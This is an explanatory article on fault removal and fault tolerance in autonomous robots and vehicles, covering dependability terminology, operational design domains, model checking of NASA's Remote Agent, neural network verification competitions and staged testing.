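# Fault removal and online fault tolerance in autonomous systems

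## What are faults, fault removal, fault tolerance and robustness?

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses and carries out its own actions, with little human supervision, in surroundings that its designers could not fully specify in advance. Examples include self-driving cars, drones, planetary rovers and delivery robots. These machines move among people and property, so their owners need grounds for trusting them. Engineers call a system dependable when such grounds exist, and they pursue dependability in two main ways. Before deployment, they find and correct faults through mathematical proof and testing. They also build extra mechanisms into the system to limit the harm, during operation, from faults they missed and situations they did not foresee.

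The vocabulary comes from computing, where a joint committee of computer scientists started work on it in 1980. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gave it a mature form and defines dependability in two ways. The older definition is the ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust. The alternative is the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable, which suits robots better because every robot fails sometimes. Dependability has several attributes, which can conflict. For example, reliability is the continuity of correct service and safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences, so keeping a delivery robot in its shed makes it very safe but stops it from delivering anything.

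### From fault to failure

A failure is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is an incorrect part of the system's internal state that can lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error. Avižienis and colleagues define it more cautiously as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause", and this qualification matters for neural networks.

A small wheeled robot carries parcels along pavements, using a laser range finder that measures distances by timing pulses of light. Water gets into the range finder, which stops detecting anything in a narrow sector to the front right. This defect is a fault. While the sector is empty, the reading "nothing there" is true and the fault is dormant. The fault becomes active when a litter bin comes into the sector and the robot's internal map shows free pavement where the bin stands. The false patch of map is an error. It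 may do no harm, because the robot may turn left before reaching the bin, or the camera may detect the bin and overwrite the patch. Otherwise the robot hits the bin, which is a failure.

Suppose a second robot has perfect hardware. Its planner, the component that chooses routes and manoeuvres, has a rule for road crossings but none for cars that reverse out of driveways, because a developer left it out a year ago. This fault has no effect for months, until a car backs out. The robot's sensors detect the car correctly, but the planner still produces a path behind it and marks the path as safe. That plan is the error, and the failure occurs when the robot moves into the car's way.

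The two chains have the same structure but need different remedies. Water damages one robot, but every robot in the fleet lacks the rule, and a second copy of the same planner, added to check the first, would lack it too. In the terminology of Avižienis and colleagues, the wet scanner is a physical fault and the missing rule is a development fault. Their third broad group, interaction faults, come from outside the system during use, such as an operator's mistake or an attack. A development fault still present at deployment is a residual fault. The missing rule is fairly easy to catch because anyone who reverses a car in front of the robot can reproduce the fault. According to Avižienis and colleagues, most residual faults in large software are harder to catch because they become active only under rare combinations of internal state and outside requests.

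A component's failure is a fault in the system that contains it. For example, the failure of a delivery robot's range finder is a fault in the robot, and the robot's failure is a fault in the delivery service. Whether an event counts as a fault or a failure therefore depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary.

### Four means, grouped in pairs

Avižienis and colleagues distinguish four means of attaining dependability. The table applies each of them to the two robots.

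| Means | Aim | Wet range finder | Missing driveway rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault prevention | Keep faults from arising or entering the system | Seal the housing | List pavement hazards before writing the planner |
| Fault removal | Reduce the number and severity of faults | Inspect the unit and replace it | Test with reversing cars, then add the rule |
| Fault tolerance | Avoid failure although faults are present | Notice that camera and range finder disagree, and slow down | Block any path that crosses a moving car's path |
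| Fault forecasting | Estimate how many faults remain, how often they will occur and what they will cause | Work out how often such units fail per thousand hours | Estimate from trials how often the planner still errs |

Prevention and removal make up fault avoidance, the attempt to build a system without faults. Tolerance and forecasting make up fault acceptance, which means living with the faults that remain. Lussier, Chatila and colleagues (2004) use the same grouping in *On Fault Tolerance and Robustness in Autonomous Systems* and explain that fault acceptance is needed because avoidance almost inevitably falls short.

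Avižienis and colleagues also pair prevention with tolerance, which provide the ability to deliver trustworthy service, and removal with forecasting, which provide confidence in that ability. For example, when a manufacturer reports a long run of tests that found no faults, those tests changed only how much confidence in the robot is justified, not the robot itself.

To remove faults, engineers verify the system against stated properties, either without running it, as in a proof, or by running it in tests. If a property does not hold, they diagnose and correct the fault, then verify again because the correction can introduce a new one. Fault tolerance consists of detecting an error and recovering from it. It is measured by coverage, the probability that the system detects and handles a fault once the fault is active. Coverage falls when the tolerance mechanism has bugs or when its designers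 assumed the wrong kinds of fault. The mechanism therefore needs fault removal as much as the rest of the system does, and neither approach can simply replace the other.

Repair is close to the boundary between fault tolerance and fault removal, which Avižienis and colleagues distinguish by whether an outside agent takes part. A robot that switches from its range finder to its camera is tolerating a fault, whereas a technician who replaces the range finder, or an engineer who loads new software over the network, is removing one. Nobody can repair the hardware of a deep space probe in flight, so the probe has to tolerate any hardware faults.

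### Robustness, and a border that is hard to draw

Roboticists used the word "robustness" loosely for a system's ability to cope with adverse situations. Lussier and colleagues mention that the Santa Fe Institute had recorded seventeen definitions of it from different sciences. If robustness means correct service in any adverse situation, it includes fault tolerance, because a fault is one kind of adverse situation. They therefore limit robustness to correct service in adverse situations that come from an uncertain environment, such as an unexpected obstacle or a change of light. They define fault tolerance as correct service despite faults in the system's own resources, such as a flat tyre, a sensor malfunction or a software fault.

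The delivery robot can meet both on one street. It needs fault tolerance to cope with its wet range finder, and robustness to deal with a sofa left across the pavement, since the sofa is not a fault in the robot. The typical techniques also differ. For the range finder, the robot needs a check that exposes the bad readings and a way to carry on without them. For the sofa, it needs to replan, and it helps to have several kinds of sensor with different weaknesses and statistical filters that allow for noisy measurements.

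When low winter sun shines into a robot's camera, the image turns white and the robot loses sight of the kerb. The cause may be the environment, since the camera is working as specified, or it may be a fault in the robot's resources, if the chosen camera was too weak. Lussier and colleagues acknowledge that the two are not always easy to tell apart in practice, especially for "input/output devices", but they do not resolve the problem. This is a significant omission, because an autonomous system relies on sensors to perceive its environment. The robot also cannot identify the cause from the image alone, because a dazzled camera and a failing one may both produce the same white image.

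*Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) calls this middle ground a performance limitation. An example is a limited ability to detect objects in some conditions. The paper lists performance limitations among the sources of dangerous events in automated cars, alongside hardware faults, systematic faults (roughly, mistakes of design and development) and situations outside the car. Some limitation is always present, but it shows only in particular situations. The paper therefore classes it as a combination of an internal and an external cause, which seems right for the dazzled camera.

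Avižienis and colleagues use an older vocabulary, in which robustness is dependability with respect to external faults. By that definition the glare is itself a fault, though it does harm only because of some internal weakness. The LAAS distinction does not count glare as a fault. That distinction is more useful for autonomous systems, despite its blurred boundary, because it separates handling faults in the robot from handling its surroundings. An engineer can go through a list of the robot's components and ask how each might break, but nobody has a corresponding list of what the robot might encounter on a street.

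### Correct service and acceptable service

All these definitions depend on the meaning of "correct service". Normally a specification, a document written beforehand, defines what the system should do. A tester can then use it to mark each result right or wrong without dispute.

Avižienis and colleagues distinguish a system's function, which is what people intend it to do, from its specification, which is the written description of that function. A robot can comply with its specification and still behave in a way its users will not accept, in which case the specification contained the fault. Avižienis and colleagues grant that failures can be "subjective and disputable" because people often notice such a fault only from its consequences.

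Suppose the specification requires the delivery robot to stop whenever it is uncertain. The robot becomes uncertain on the dropped kerb at a crossing and stops there, so a wheelchair user cannot get off the road. This is correct service according to the specification, but nobody at the crossing would consider it acceptable.

People judge afterwards whether the service was acceptable, based on what the system did, perhaps in a situation that the document never mentioned. For robustness, this is often the only standard available. The definition by Lussier and colleagues is a little strained here because it requires correct service in situations that are only "implicitly-defined". If nobody wrote down the situation, probably nobody wrote down the right response to it. A developer can check in advance whether service is correct, but can only predict whether people will find it acceptable, and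 may be wrong.

### Where the faults sit

An autonomous system has four main parts. Perception turns sensor data into a picture of the surroundings. Planning picks actions that should lead to the goal. Execution breaks the plan into steps, starts them and reacts when one goes wrong. Control turns each step into commands to motors and brakes, many times a second. Lussier and colleagues describe the common three-layer arrangement, with a decisional layer on top, an executive layer below it and a functional layer next to the hardware. The automated car of Törngren and colleagues runs a similar loop of monitoring, analysis, planning and execution, with a shared store of knowledge such as maps and vehicle models.

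Errors pass along this line from one stage to the next. In the case of the wet range finder, perception passed on a false map. The later stages all worked as designed. The planner chose a path that was good on that map, and execution and control followed it into the bin.

The decision-making component sets a delivery robot apart from a lift, and a later paper from the LAAS group, *Fault Tolerance in Autonomous Systems* (2005), concentrates on it. One can split the component into knowledge and inference. Knowledge is the information it stores: maps, rules, and models of what each action requires, consumes and brings about. Inference is the procedure that draws conclusions from this information, for instance by searching through possible sequences of actions. The missing driveway rule is a fault in knowledge, as is an entry that gives the battery life as five hours when it is three in frost.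 A programming mistake that makes the search skip some options is a fault in inference.

Lussier and colleagues describe decision procedures by three properties:

- soundness, which means that the conclusions are true under the system's assumptions;
- completeness, which means that the procedure will eventually reach any true conclusion;
- tractability, which means that it needs only polynomial time and space, so that the effort does not explode as problems grow.

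A proof that a planner's inference is sound shows that its conclusions follow from the system's assumptions, but not that the system's knowledge is true. For example, a sound planner given the wrong battery figure can reason correctly and still produce a plan that strands the robot two kilometres from home.

Many planning problems are intractable, meaning they are too hard to solve exactly in reasonable time. Designers therefore use heuristics, or rules of thumb, and give up some soundness or completeness for speed. The planner may then report that no route exists when there is one. It is not obvious that this is a fault, because the designers accepted the limitation knowingly. Avižienis and colleagues classify it as a deliberate but non-malicious development fault, which generally results from a trade-off. They add that people often recognise such faults only after the system has behaved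 unacceptably.

### What counts as a fault in a neural network

Much of modern perception relies on neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights fitted to examples during training. When a network misses a pedestrian at dusk, engineers cannot point to a line of code as the fault.

*Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019) classifies the faults that developers report, drawing on 1,059 items from the code-sharing site GitHub and the question forum Stack Overflow, and on interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners. It sorts the resulting 375 faults into five groups: the structure of the model, the shape and format of its inputs, training, the use of graphics processors, and calls to the programming framework. Training, which includes the training data, was the largest group. Many of the data faults would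 have been missed without the interviews. "Not enough training data" came up 14 times in the interviews and never in the online material, while wrong labels came up 12 times in the interviews and once online. In a follow-up survey of 21 other developers, 95% had run into trouble with training data. The samples are small and few of these people build robots, but the main point, that a network can be faulty even when the code that builds it has no bugs, hardly depends on the numbers.

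Recognising a fault in a finished network is harder. A single wrong answer does not prove that the network has a fault, because networks are statistical and nobody can guarantee perfect accuracy (*Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software*, 2024). Counting wrong answers is also misleading, since one cause can produce hundreds of them. *CAFD* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand, 2026) therefore defines faults as distinct root causes of failures and estimates their number by clustering. A separate, already trained image network turns each image that the tested network got wrong into a set of features. An algorithm then compresses these features and groups images whose compressed features are similar, and each cluster counts as one fault. For example, pedestrians at dusk might form one cluster and cyclists with trailers another. A set of test images detects a fault if it contains at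 least one image from that fault's cluster.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues described this method in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021). They call it an approximation and note that the only way to address such faults is to retrain the network. Correction is therefore less precise than in the planner. Adding the driveway rule changes one rule, while retraining on dusk images can change weights throughout the network, so the dusk cluster may shrink and a new one appear elsewhere. A cluster is also a group of inputs, so it doesn't locate the fault inside the network. Its boundaries depend on the chosen feature extractor and settings, so the fault count is best treated as a working estimate.

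Because a fault is defined as the *adjudged or hypothesised* cause of an error, engineers can reasonably call a gap in the training data the fault if adding more dusk images eliminates the misses. If a few misses remain whatever they try, each one still puts an error into the robot's internal state, whether or not anyone can identify its cause, and the rest of the robot has to cope with that error.

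### An environment that nobody can list

The gap in the data and the gap in the planner's rules both exist because nobody thought of the situation, or nobody thought it would matter. Törngren and colleagues say it is intrinsically hard to anticipate every situation. The designers of a factory robot in a cage can list every object it will ever meet, but a robot on a pavement may meet sofas, burst water mains, and children in costumes. Avižienis and colleagues count omissions in the description of the use environment among the faults a specification can contain, and the specification for a robot on a public street almost certainly has at least one.

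Developers usually respond by restricting the environment in which the system operates. An operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of operating conditions a system is designed for. The definition comes from the engineering society SAE International. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) repeats it and lists typical restrictions on geography, weather, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. ASAM, an automotive standards association, gives the example of a motorway system limited to four-lane divided motorways in dry conditions, and contrasts it with low-speed shuttles on fixed urban routes among pedestrians and cyclists. For the delivery robot, the domain might be the pavements of three mapped districts, in daylight and above freezing.

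The operational design domain (ODD) is tied to the levels of driving automation defined in the joint ISO and SAE *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021). A Level 3 system drives within its ODD and needs a person ready to take over. A Level 4 system handles that fallback itself, for instance within a geofenced city centre. At Level 5 the ODD has no limits, according to the ISO standard *Road Vehicles* (2023), which sets out how developers should describe an ODD, including its static and dynamic attributes.

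According to guidance from the University of York, a developer must then demonstrate that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state or hands control back to a human driver. If the developer cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within the domain, the developer may have to narrow it.

Narrowing the ODD helps only so far, because an ODD bounds the operating conditions but does not list the events that can occur within them. Even if the robot's owners rule out dusk, cars will still reverse out of driveways at noon. Törngren and colleagues note that there are practical limits to how far an ODD can be restricted before the function becomes less useful. The vehicle must also detect when it reaches the end of its ODD, which again depends on perception. A robot that must stop when fog rolls in may have to recognise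 the fog using a camera whose view the fog obscures.

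## What can formal verification prove before deployment?

Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that a property holds in every case. A test shows what the delivery robot's planner did when one car reversed out of one driveway, while a proof would cover any speed and any starting time for the car. Engineers have to supply a model of the system, a precisely written property and a set of assumptions about the surroundings, and the proof covers only these.

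### Model checking

A model checker is a program that examines every state a model can reach. Suppose the delivery robot runs two programs side by side. One uses a camera to check the road and sets a flag to "clear" or "occupied". The other reads the flag and, if it is clear, commits to crossing and then starts the wheels. A model of this system needs variables for the road (clear or occupied), the flag (clear or occupied) and the robot (waiting, committed or crossing), which gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 possible states. The model also lists the steps that lead from one state to another, such as a car arriving.

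Engineers write the property in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. In linear temporal logic, □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". The formula □(start → road clear) requires that the robot never starts to cross while a car is in the road. The formula □(waiting → ◇crossing) requires that a waiting robot eventually gets to cross.

The model checker begins at the initial state and follows every permitted step, storing the states it has visited so that it does not explore them twice. For □(start → road clear) it soon finds a violation and prints the path that leads there:

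1. The road and the flag are both clear, and the robot is waiting.
2. The robot reads the flag and commits to crossing.
3. A car arrives.
4. The robot starts its wheels.

This path is a counterexample. Updating the flag after step 2 would not help, because the robot has already read it. The gap between steps 2 and 4 might last a few milliseconds, so testers could run the robot for weeks without a car arriving during that gap. The model checker tries that ordering along with all the others. If it checks every state and finds no violation, the property holds for the model.

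*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how SPIN, a widely used model checker, checks a model against a property written as a temporal formula. Engineers write the model in the PROMELA language. SPIN negates the formula and turns it into an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that break the property. It then combines this automaton with the model and searches for a run that both allow. To save work, it skips redundant orderings of independent steps that lead to the same state.

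The main obstacle to formal verification is the number of states. Thirty yes-or-no variables already allow about a billion combinations. In *Software Construction and Analysis Tools for Future Space Missions*, Lowry explains that the problem is worse for software than for digital circuits. Circuits have regular, repetitive layouts, and long-distance wiring is costly, which limits interactions between distant parts. Distant parts of a program interact all the time, and the number of states grows exponentially with the memory the program uses.

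Engineers simplify their model of a program, a step called abstraction. If the simplified model allows more behaviour than the real program, it keeps every real error but may add false alarms. If it leaves behaviour out, it may hide errors. Tools have made the work faster. According to Lowry, the amount of code one person could analyse in a day at NASA's Ames Research Center rose from 30 lines in 1997 to 1,000 in 2002.

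### Remote Agent

NASA's Remote Agent was an autonomous controller for the space probe Deep Space 1. A planner turned mission goals into a sequence of tasks, an executive carried out the tasks, and a diagnosis component called Livingstone monitored for failures and suggested recoveries. In April and May 1997, while the software was still in development, Havelund's group at Ames used the SPIN model checker to check the executive's core services.

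The executive ran many tasks at once. A task that needed the camera on locked that condition in a table so that no other task could switch the camera off. A background program, the daemon, stayed idle until something changed. It then compared the lock table with a database of actual conditions on board and started a recovery if they disagreed. The researchers reduced about 3,000 lines of LISP code to 500 lines of PROMELA. This took about 12 person-weeks, and the checking took about one week. Each search visited between 3,000 and 200,000 states and took at most 20 seconds.

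They checked two properties. A task had to release all its locks before it ended, and if a locked condition broke, every task that relied on it eventually had to stop. The checks exposed five problems. The paper's abstract and co-author Pecheur's slides call all five concurrency errors, meaning errors in how simultaneous processes interact, but the details in the body of the paper support that label for only four. One of the four broke the lock-release property, and three broke the property about stopping tasks. The fifth problem was a harmless inefficiency in which code ran twice.

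One of the four followed the same pattern as the robot's crossing error. Before going to sleep, the daemon checked a counter for changes that had occurred while it was busy. If a change came between this check and the sleep, the daemon missed it. The researchers suggested putting the check and the sleep into a critical section, a stretch of code that other processes cannot interrupt.

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on 17 May 1999. It had achieved 70% of its objectives by 7 a.m. the next day, when the ground team noticed that it had not carried out a command as expected. The executive had deadlocked because two of its processes were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. The team used data from the spacecraft to find the cause by late afternoon. That Friday, they ran a new six-hour scenario that covered the remaining objectives.

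The flight error and the 1997 daemon error both consisted of a check followed by a wait, without a critical section around them. The 1997 study was a trial of the technique and covered only part of the executive. After it ended, programmers repeated the mistake in different code, which failed in flight two years after the study had identified the problem.

Extensive testing had missed the deadlock that occurred in flight. Tests on simpler simulators exposed between 100 and 200 bugs over 18 months. Havelund and colleagues report more than 300 hours of system-level tests in which the deadlock never appeared. *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which ran the mission, quotes a team member's estimate of about 3,000 ground runs. The deadlock depended on the exact timing of two processes, which testers did not control.

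After the flight, the Ames group tested whether model checking could have caught the error. They received the source code on the Friday without being told where the fault was. One team picked out about 700 suspicious lines and gave them to another team, which built a model in Java. A tool called Java PathFinder translated the model for SPIN, which reported the deadlock on the Sunday. This is weaker evidence than the 1997 result. In 1997 nobody had known there was an error to find, but this time the group knew that a failure had occurred and that it involved communication between a planner process and an executive process. Members of both teams also recognised the pattern from 1997.

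The Deep Space 1 team found and explained the fault behind the flight error and wrote a correction. They never sent it to the spacecraft because they judged a repeat very unlikely and the correction insufficiently tested.

### Theorem proving

A theorem prover works with formulas instead of listing states, so it can handle quantities that vary continuously, such as speed and distance. A person often supplies the main idea of the proof, and the program checks every step.

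If the delivery robot drives at speed *v* towards a litter bin at distance *d* and can brake at a rate *b*, it needs *v*²/2*b* metres to stop, so it is safe while *v*² ≤ 2*bd*. We can prove that braking keeps it safe by tracking the margin 2*bd* − *v*². During braking, the distance shrinks at rate *v* and the speed shrinks at rate *b*, so the margin changes at a rate of −2*bv* + 2*vb* = 0. The margin therefore stays constant, and if it is zero or positive when braking starts, it remains so. A condition that stays true once it is true is called an invariant, and the proof of this one holds for every speed and distance.

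A real controller makes a decision only every *T* seconds and may be accelerating at a rate *a* in the meantime. It may accelerate only if the robot could still stop after the next interval:

(*v* + *aT*)² ≤ 2*b*(*d* − *vT* − *aT*²/2)

At 2 metres per second, with *a* = 1, *b* = 2 and *T* = 0.5, the robot needs about 2.7 metres. If wet leaves halve its braking rate, it needs 4.25 metres. The proof is still valid, but the 2.7-metre distance is safe only if the robot can brake at the original rate.

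KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that combine control decisions with continuous motion, and *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies it to a car under neural control. Theorem provers can also help to write software. Lowry describes Amphion/NAV, a NASA tool that takes a description of a vehicle's sensors, motion and geometry and produces code to estimate its position, speed and orientation. A theorem prover derives a program from this description and a set of axioms, and further transformations turn it into C++. Reviewers can trace each line back to the part of the description it came from. The code uses Kalman filters, whose estimates are optimal for linear systems with a particular kind of random noise, so an engineer still has to judge whether the real sensors are close enough to these conditions.

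Model checking suits the execution layer, where a modest number of discrete states can occur in a vast number of orders. It also suits a system's decision-making rules. For example, researchers have written a few of the Rules of the Air in temporal logic and used SPIN to check a drone's decision-making program against them. Theorem proving suits control, where physics matters, and the planner's inference procedure, whose soundness is a mathematical claim about an algorithm. Perception needs different tools because much of it relies on neural networks.

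### Bounds and cases in a neural network

A trained network is a mathematical function, so engineers can prove properties of it. Many networks use the operation ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. To verify such a network, engineers fix a range for its inputs and a condition on its output, then check whether any input in the range produces an output that breaks the condition.

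Interval bound propagation, the simplest verification method, passes ranges through a network in place of single numbers. It cannot prove, for example, that the network *y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) never exceeds 1.5 when *x* is between −1 and 1. Both *x* and −*x* lie between −1 and 1, so the method bounds each ReLU between 0 and 1, and their sum between 0 and 2. The sum could reach 2 only if *x* were 1 and −1 at the same time, but the intervals do not record that both terms depend on the same *x*.

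Splitting the problem into cases solves this. If *x* is between 0 and 1, the second term is zero and *y* = *x*. If *x* is between −1 and 0, the first term is zero and *y* = −*x*. In both cases *y* is at most 1, so the property holds. The bound is exact because the network outputs 1 when *x* is −1 or 1.

Tighter bounds sometimes make splitting unnecessary. For *z* between −1 and 1, the line (*z* + 1)/2 is never below ReLU(*z*). Replacing each ReLU with this line gives *y* ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 + (−*x* + 1)/2 = 1, because *x* cancels out. Linear bound propagation carries such linear bounds through the whole network.

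In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the true curves add up, so a verifier usually has to split the problem into cases as well. Each neuron whose input might be positive or negative creates two cases, so 50 such neurons give up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion. Verifiers handle this with branch and bound, in which they compute bounds for a case, set it aside if the bounds prove the property, and otherwise split it further. The search ends when the verifier has proved the property for every case, found a counterexample or run out of time.

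### How far the verifiers get

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, measures progress, and it grew between 2025 and 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 8 teams and 16 main-track benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools and 24 main-track benchmarks. The 2026 benchmarks contained 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The networks ranged from about 100 to 138 million parameters. The winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 instances (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A deliberately simple tool that looked for counterexamples and then computed bounds without splitting solved 46%.

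The table gives the winner's results on a selection of benchmarks, based on the figures in Ladner and colleagues.

| What the network does | Parameters | Instances | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises aircraft on turns to avoid collisions (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images | 203,000 | 60 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
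| Labels indoor objects while the camera moves slightly | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Recognises traffic signs | 905,000 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifies small images with a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Classifies photographs (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The winner proved every property of the largest network but left 77 instances unresolved for two transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Difficulty also depends on the type of network and on how much the property allows the input to vary. Some of the VGGNet16 properties allow only a single pixel to change. The 94% is not an estimate for networks in general, because participants voted on the benchmarks and the designers of several had filtered out easy instances.

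Results on ACAS Xu show how quickly verification tools have improved. Its 45 small networks take five numbers that describe the positions and motion of two aircraft. When researchers first checked these networks, verifying a single property took anywhere from seconds to days, and some checks never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

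Verifiers are software and have faults of their own. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer. Undetected errors are more worrying. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, 77 more than the winner. It may be better at transformers, but the benchmark's designers had removed most instances with counterexamples, so a false proof would probably have escaped notice.

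Rounding also causes trouble, because most verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers, while a computer keeps only a limited number of digits. On a benchmark for adaptive cruise control, the scores imply that alpha-beta-CROWN proved at least one instance for which another tool submitted a counterexample. Neither tool lost points, probably because the rules accept a counterexample that misses the limit by up to 0.0001 but do not let it overturn a proof. A margin that small rarely matters on a road, but the proof still applies to a slightly different function from the one the computer runs.

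Language models have begun to change how people build these tools. Wehbe and Bak of Stony Brook University developed the runner-up, Vibecheck, over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant. It solved 3,108 main-track instances, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers. That is impressive for code written by a language model, although people still wrote the properties to be verified. The organisers hope eventually to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Users would then have to trust only the checker, even if a language model wrote the verifier.

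### Closing the loop

The ACAS Xu results apply to single outputs of a network. They do not prove that two aircraft will stay apart, because each turn changes the aircraft's position and therefore the network's next input. Closed-loop verification adds a model of the physical system. It starts from a set of possible states, computes every command the network could give, moves the states forward one step and repeats.

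Overestimates can grow at every step. Suppose *x* is the delivery robot's sideways distance from the middle of the pavement, and its controller makes a correction of −*x*/2 at each step. The true distance halves each time. But if the robot starts within 1 metre of the middle, a calculation with plain intervals puts the correction between −0.5 and 0.5 and the new position between −1.5 and 1.5. After another step, the range extends to 2.25 metres on each side. The calculation leaves out the fact that the correction depends on the position, so it wrongly suggests that the controller could drive the robot into the road. Tools such as CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, use shapes called zonotopes, which preserve such dependencies.

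This method covers only as many steps as the tool computes, whereas a safety certificate can cover unlimited time. Like the braking invariant, the certificate defines a set of states in which no state may be unsafe and every state must lead to another in the set. A VNN-COMP benchmark called cersyve requires tools to check both conditions over an entire bounded range of states, for control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools settled all 12 instances, with six proofs and six counterexamples.

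In another benchmark, tools must determine whether a neural controller brings a small four-rotor drone back to a stable position. Alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 instances, while no other tool proved any. The designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network that approximates them, which makes the problem easier for the tools. The proofs therefore apply to the approximation, and someone must show separately that it is close enough to the real drone.

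These systems are very small compared with an automated car, whose surroundings include other road users. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026), from the field's own competition, covers neural controllers in a loop with physical models. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still lists scale as an open challenge, along with the limited range of properties that engineers can express for neural networks. Controllers also act on estimates of the state, which may be wrong. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) addresses this problem with a method that works out which states could lead to failure under the worst disturbance.

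### Does a proof remove faults?

A proof shows that the model contains no fault of the kind that the property describes, but it does not itself remove faults. Proofs are useful, especially for timing errors, but faults can remain in the model, the assumptions or the property itself.

The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander on arrival at Mars shows how a wrong assumption could make a proof misleading. According to Lowry, the most probable cause was that the probe's legs bounced as they unfolded at an altitude of 1.5 kilometres, triggering the sensors meant to detect the ground. The software stored this signal and shut off the engines when it began to check for touchdown at 30 metres. If engineers had tried to prove beforehand that the engines stop only after touchdown, the proof would have succeeded with a model that let the sensors fire only on the ground. A model that let the sensors fire at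 any time would have produced the accident as a counterexample, but the engineers would have had to think of including that possibility.

The property being verified can also be wrong. The rule that made the delivery robot stop on the dropped kerb was a mistake, but engineers could still correctly prove that the robot obeys it.

For perception, engineers often cannot write down the property they want to prove. The network should report a pedestrian exactly when there is one, but nobody has formally defined a pedestrian in terms of pixels. If such a definition existed, engineers could program it directly and would hardly need the network. They usually prove local robustness instead, which means that the network's answer stays the same if every pixel of a given image changes by no more than a small amount. This rules out some strange failures, but it doesn't show that the network will detect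 a pedestrian in a different image. If the network misclassified the original image, the proof shows only that it gives the same wrong answer for all the neighbouring images.

The permitted changes are often very small. In the benchmark with indoor objects, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a fraction of a thousandth of a degree. Robustness to larger changes is harder to prove. The competition included a set of networks trained with methods designed to make proofs easier. On a standard collection of small images, one of these networks classified 84% correctly and was proved robust for 66% when each colour value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255. For a similar network and changes of up to 8 steps, the figures were 57% and 35%.

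The aircraft taxiing benchmark avoids the need for the missing definition by adding a second network, which generates the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent variations in the scene. Engineers can then state the property in terms of position and heading, which do have definitions. The proof holds for every image the generator can produce within the stated ranges, but it does not cover scenes the generator cannot produce, which might include wet tarmac at sunset.

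Perception is only one part of the system. Engineers can specify the positions, speeds, modes and messages that planners, controllers and the interfaces between components handle. The Remote Agent errors were serious, and they were in code of this kind. Writing the specification is still hard. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) states that engineers could not yet turn written standards into formal specifications for verification tools, and that most standards barely covered autonomy or uncertainty. That judgement is six years old, but part of the difficulty is deciding what the rules mean, which faster verifiers do not solve. For example, engineers must decide how many metres of distance satisfy a rule that requires drivers to take reasonable care.

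The reply works best when engineers state precisely what the rest of the system needs from perception. For the delivery robot, they might assume that perception never overestimates the distance to an obstacle by more than half a metre. They can then add half a metre to the braking condition and prove that the robot stops in time. The proof covers the planner and the controller and shows how accurate perception has to be, but it cannot show that perception is that accurate on a wet street. The robot can check parts of the assumption as it drives, but engineers have to test before deployment to find out how often the assumption fails.

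## How does testing find faults in an autonomous system?

Engineers test a system by running all or part of it under chosen conditions and judging what it does. Each test covers only one case, so they have to pick cases likely to expose a fault. They also have to recognise failures, which can be difficult.

### From the bench to the street

Developers usually start with cheap tests of small parts and finish with expensive tests of the whole machine. At each stage they replace something simulated with something real. The table gives an example of a fault that each stage could expose in the delivery robot.

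| Stage | What is real | A fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Component test | One piece of software | The range finder's driver confuses metres with centimetres |
| Simulation | All the software | The planner has no rule for reversing cars |
| Hardware in the loop | The software and the onboard computer, connected to a simulated street | The onboard computer plans more slowly than a desktop machine, so the robot brakes late |
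| Closed track | The whole robot, with staged hazards | The robot needs more distance to stop on wet leaves than the designers assumed |
| Supervised field trial | The robot and the street, with a person ready to intervene | The robot freezes when children crowd around it |

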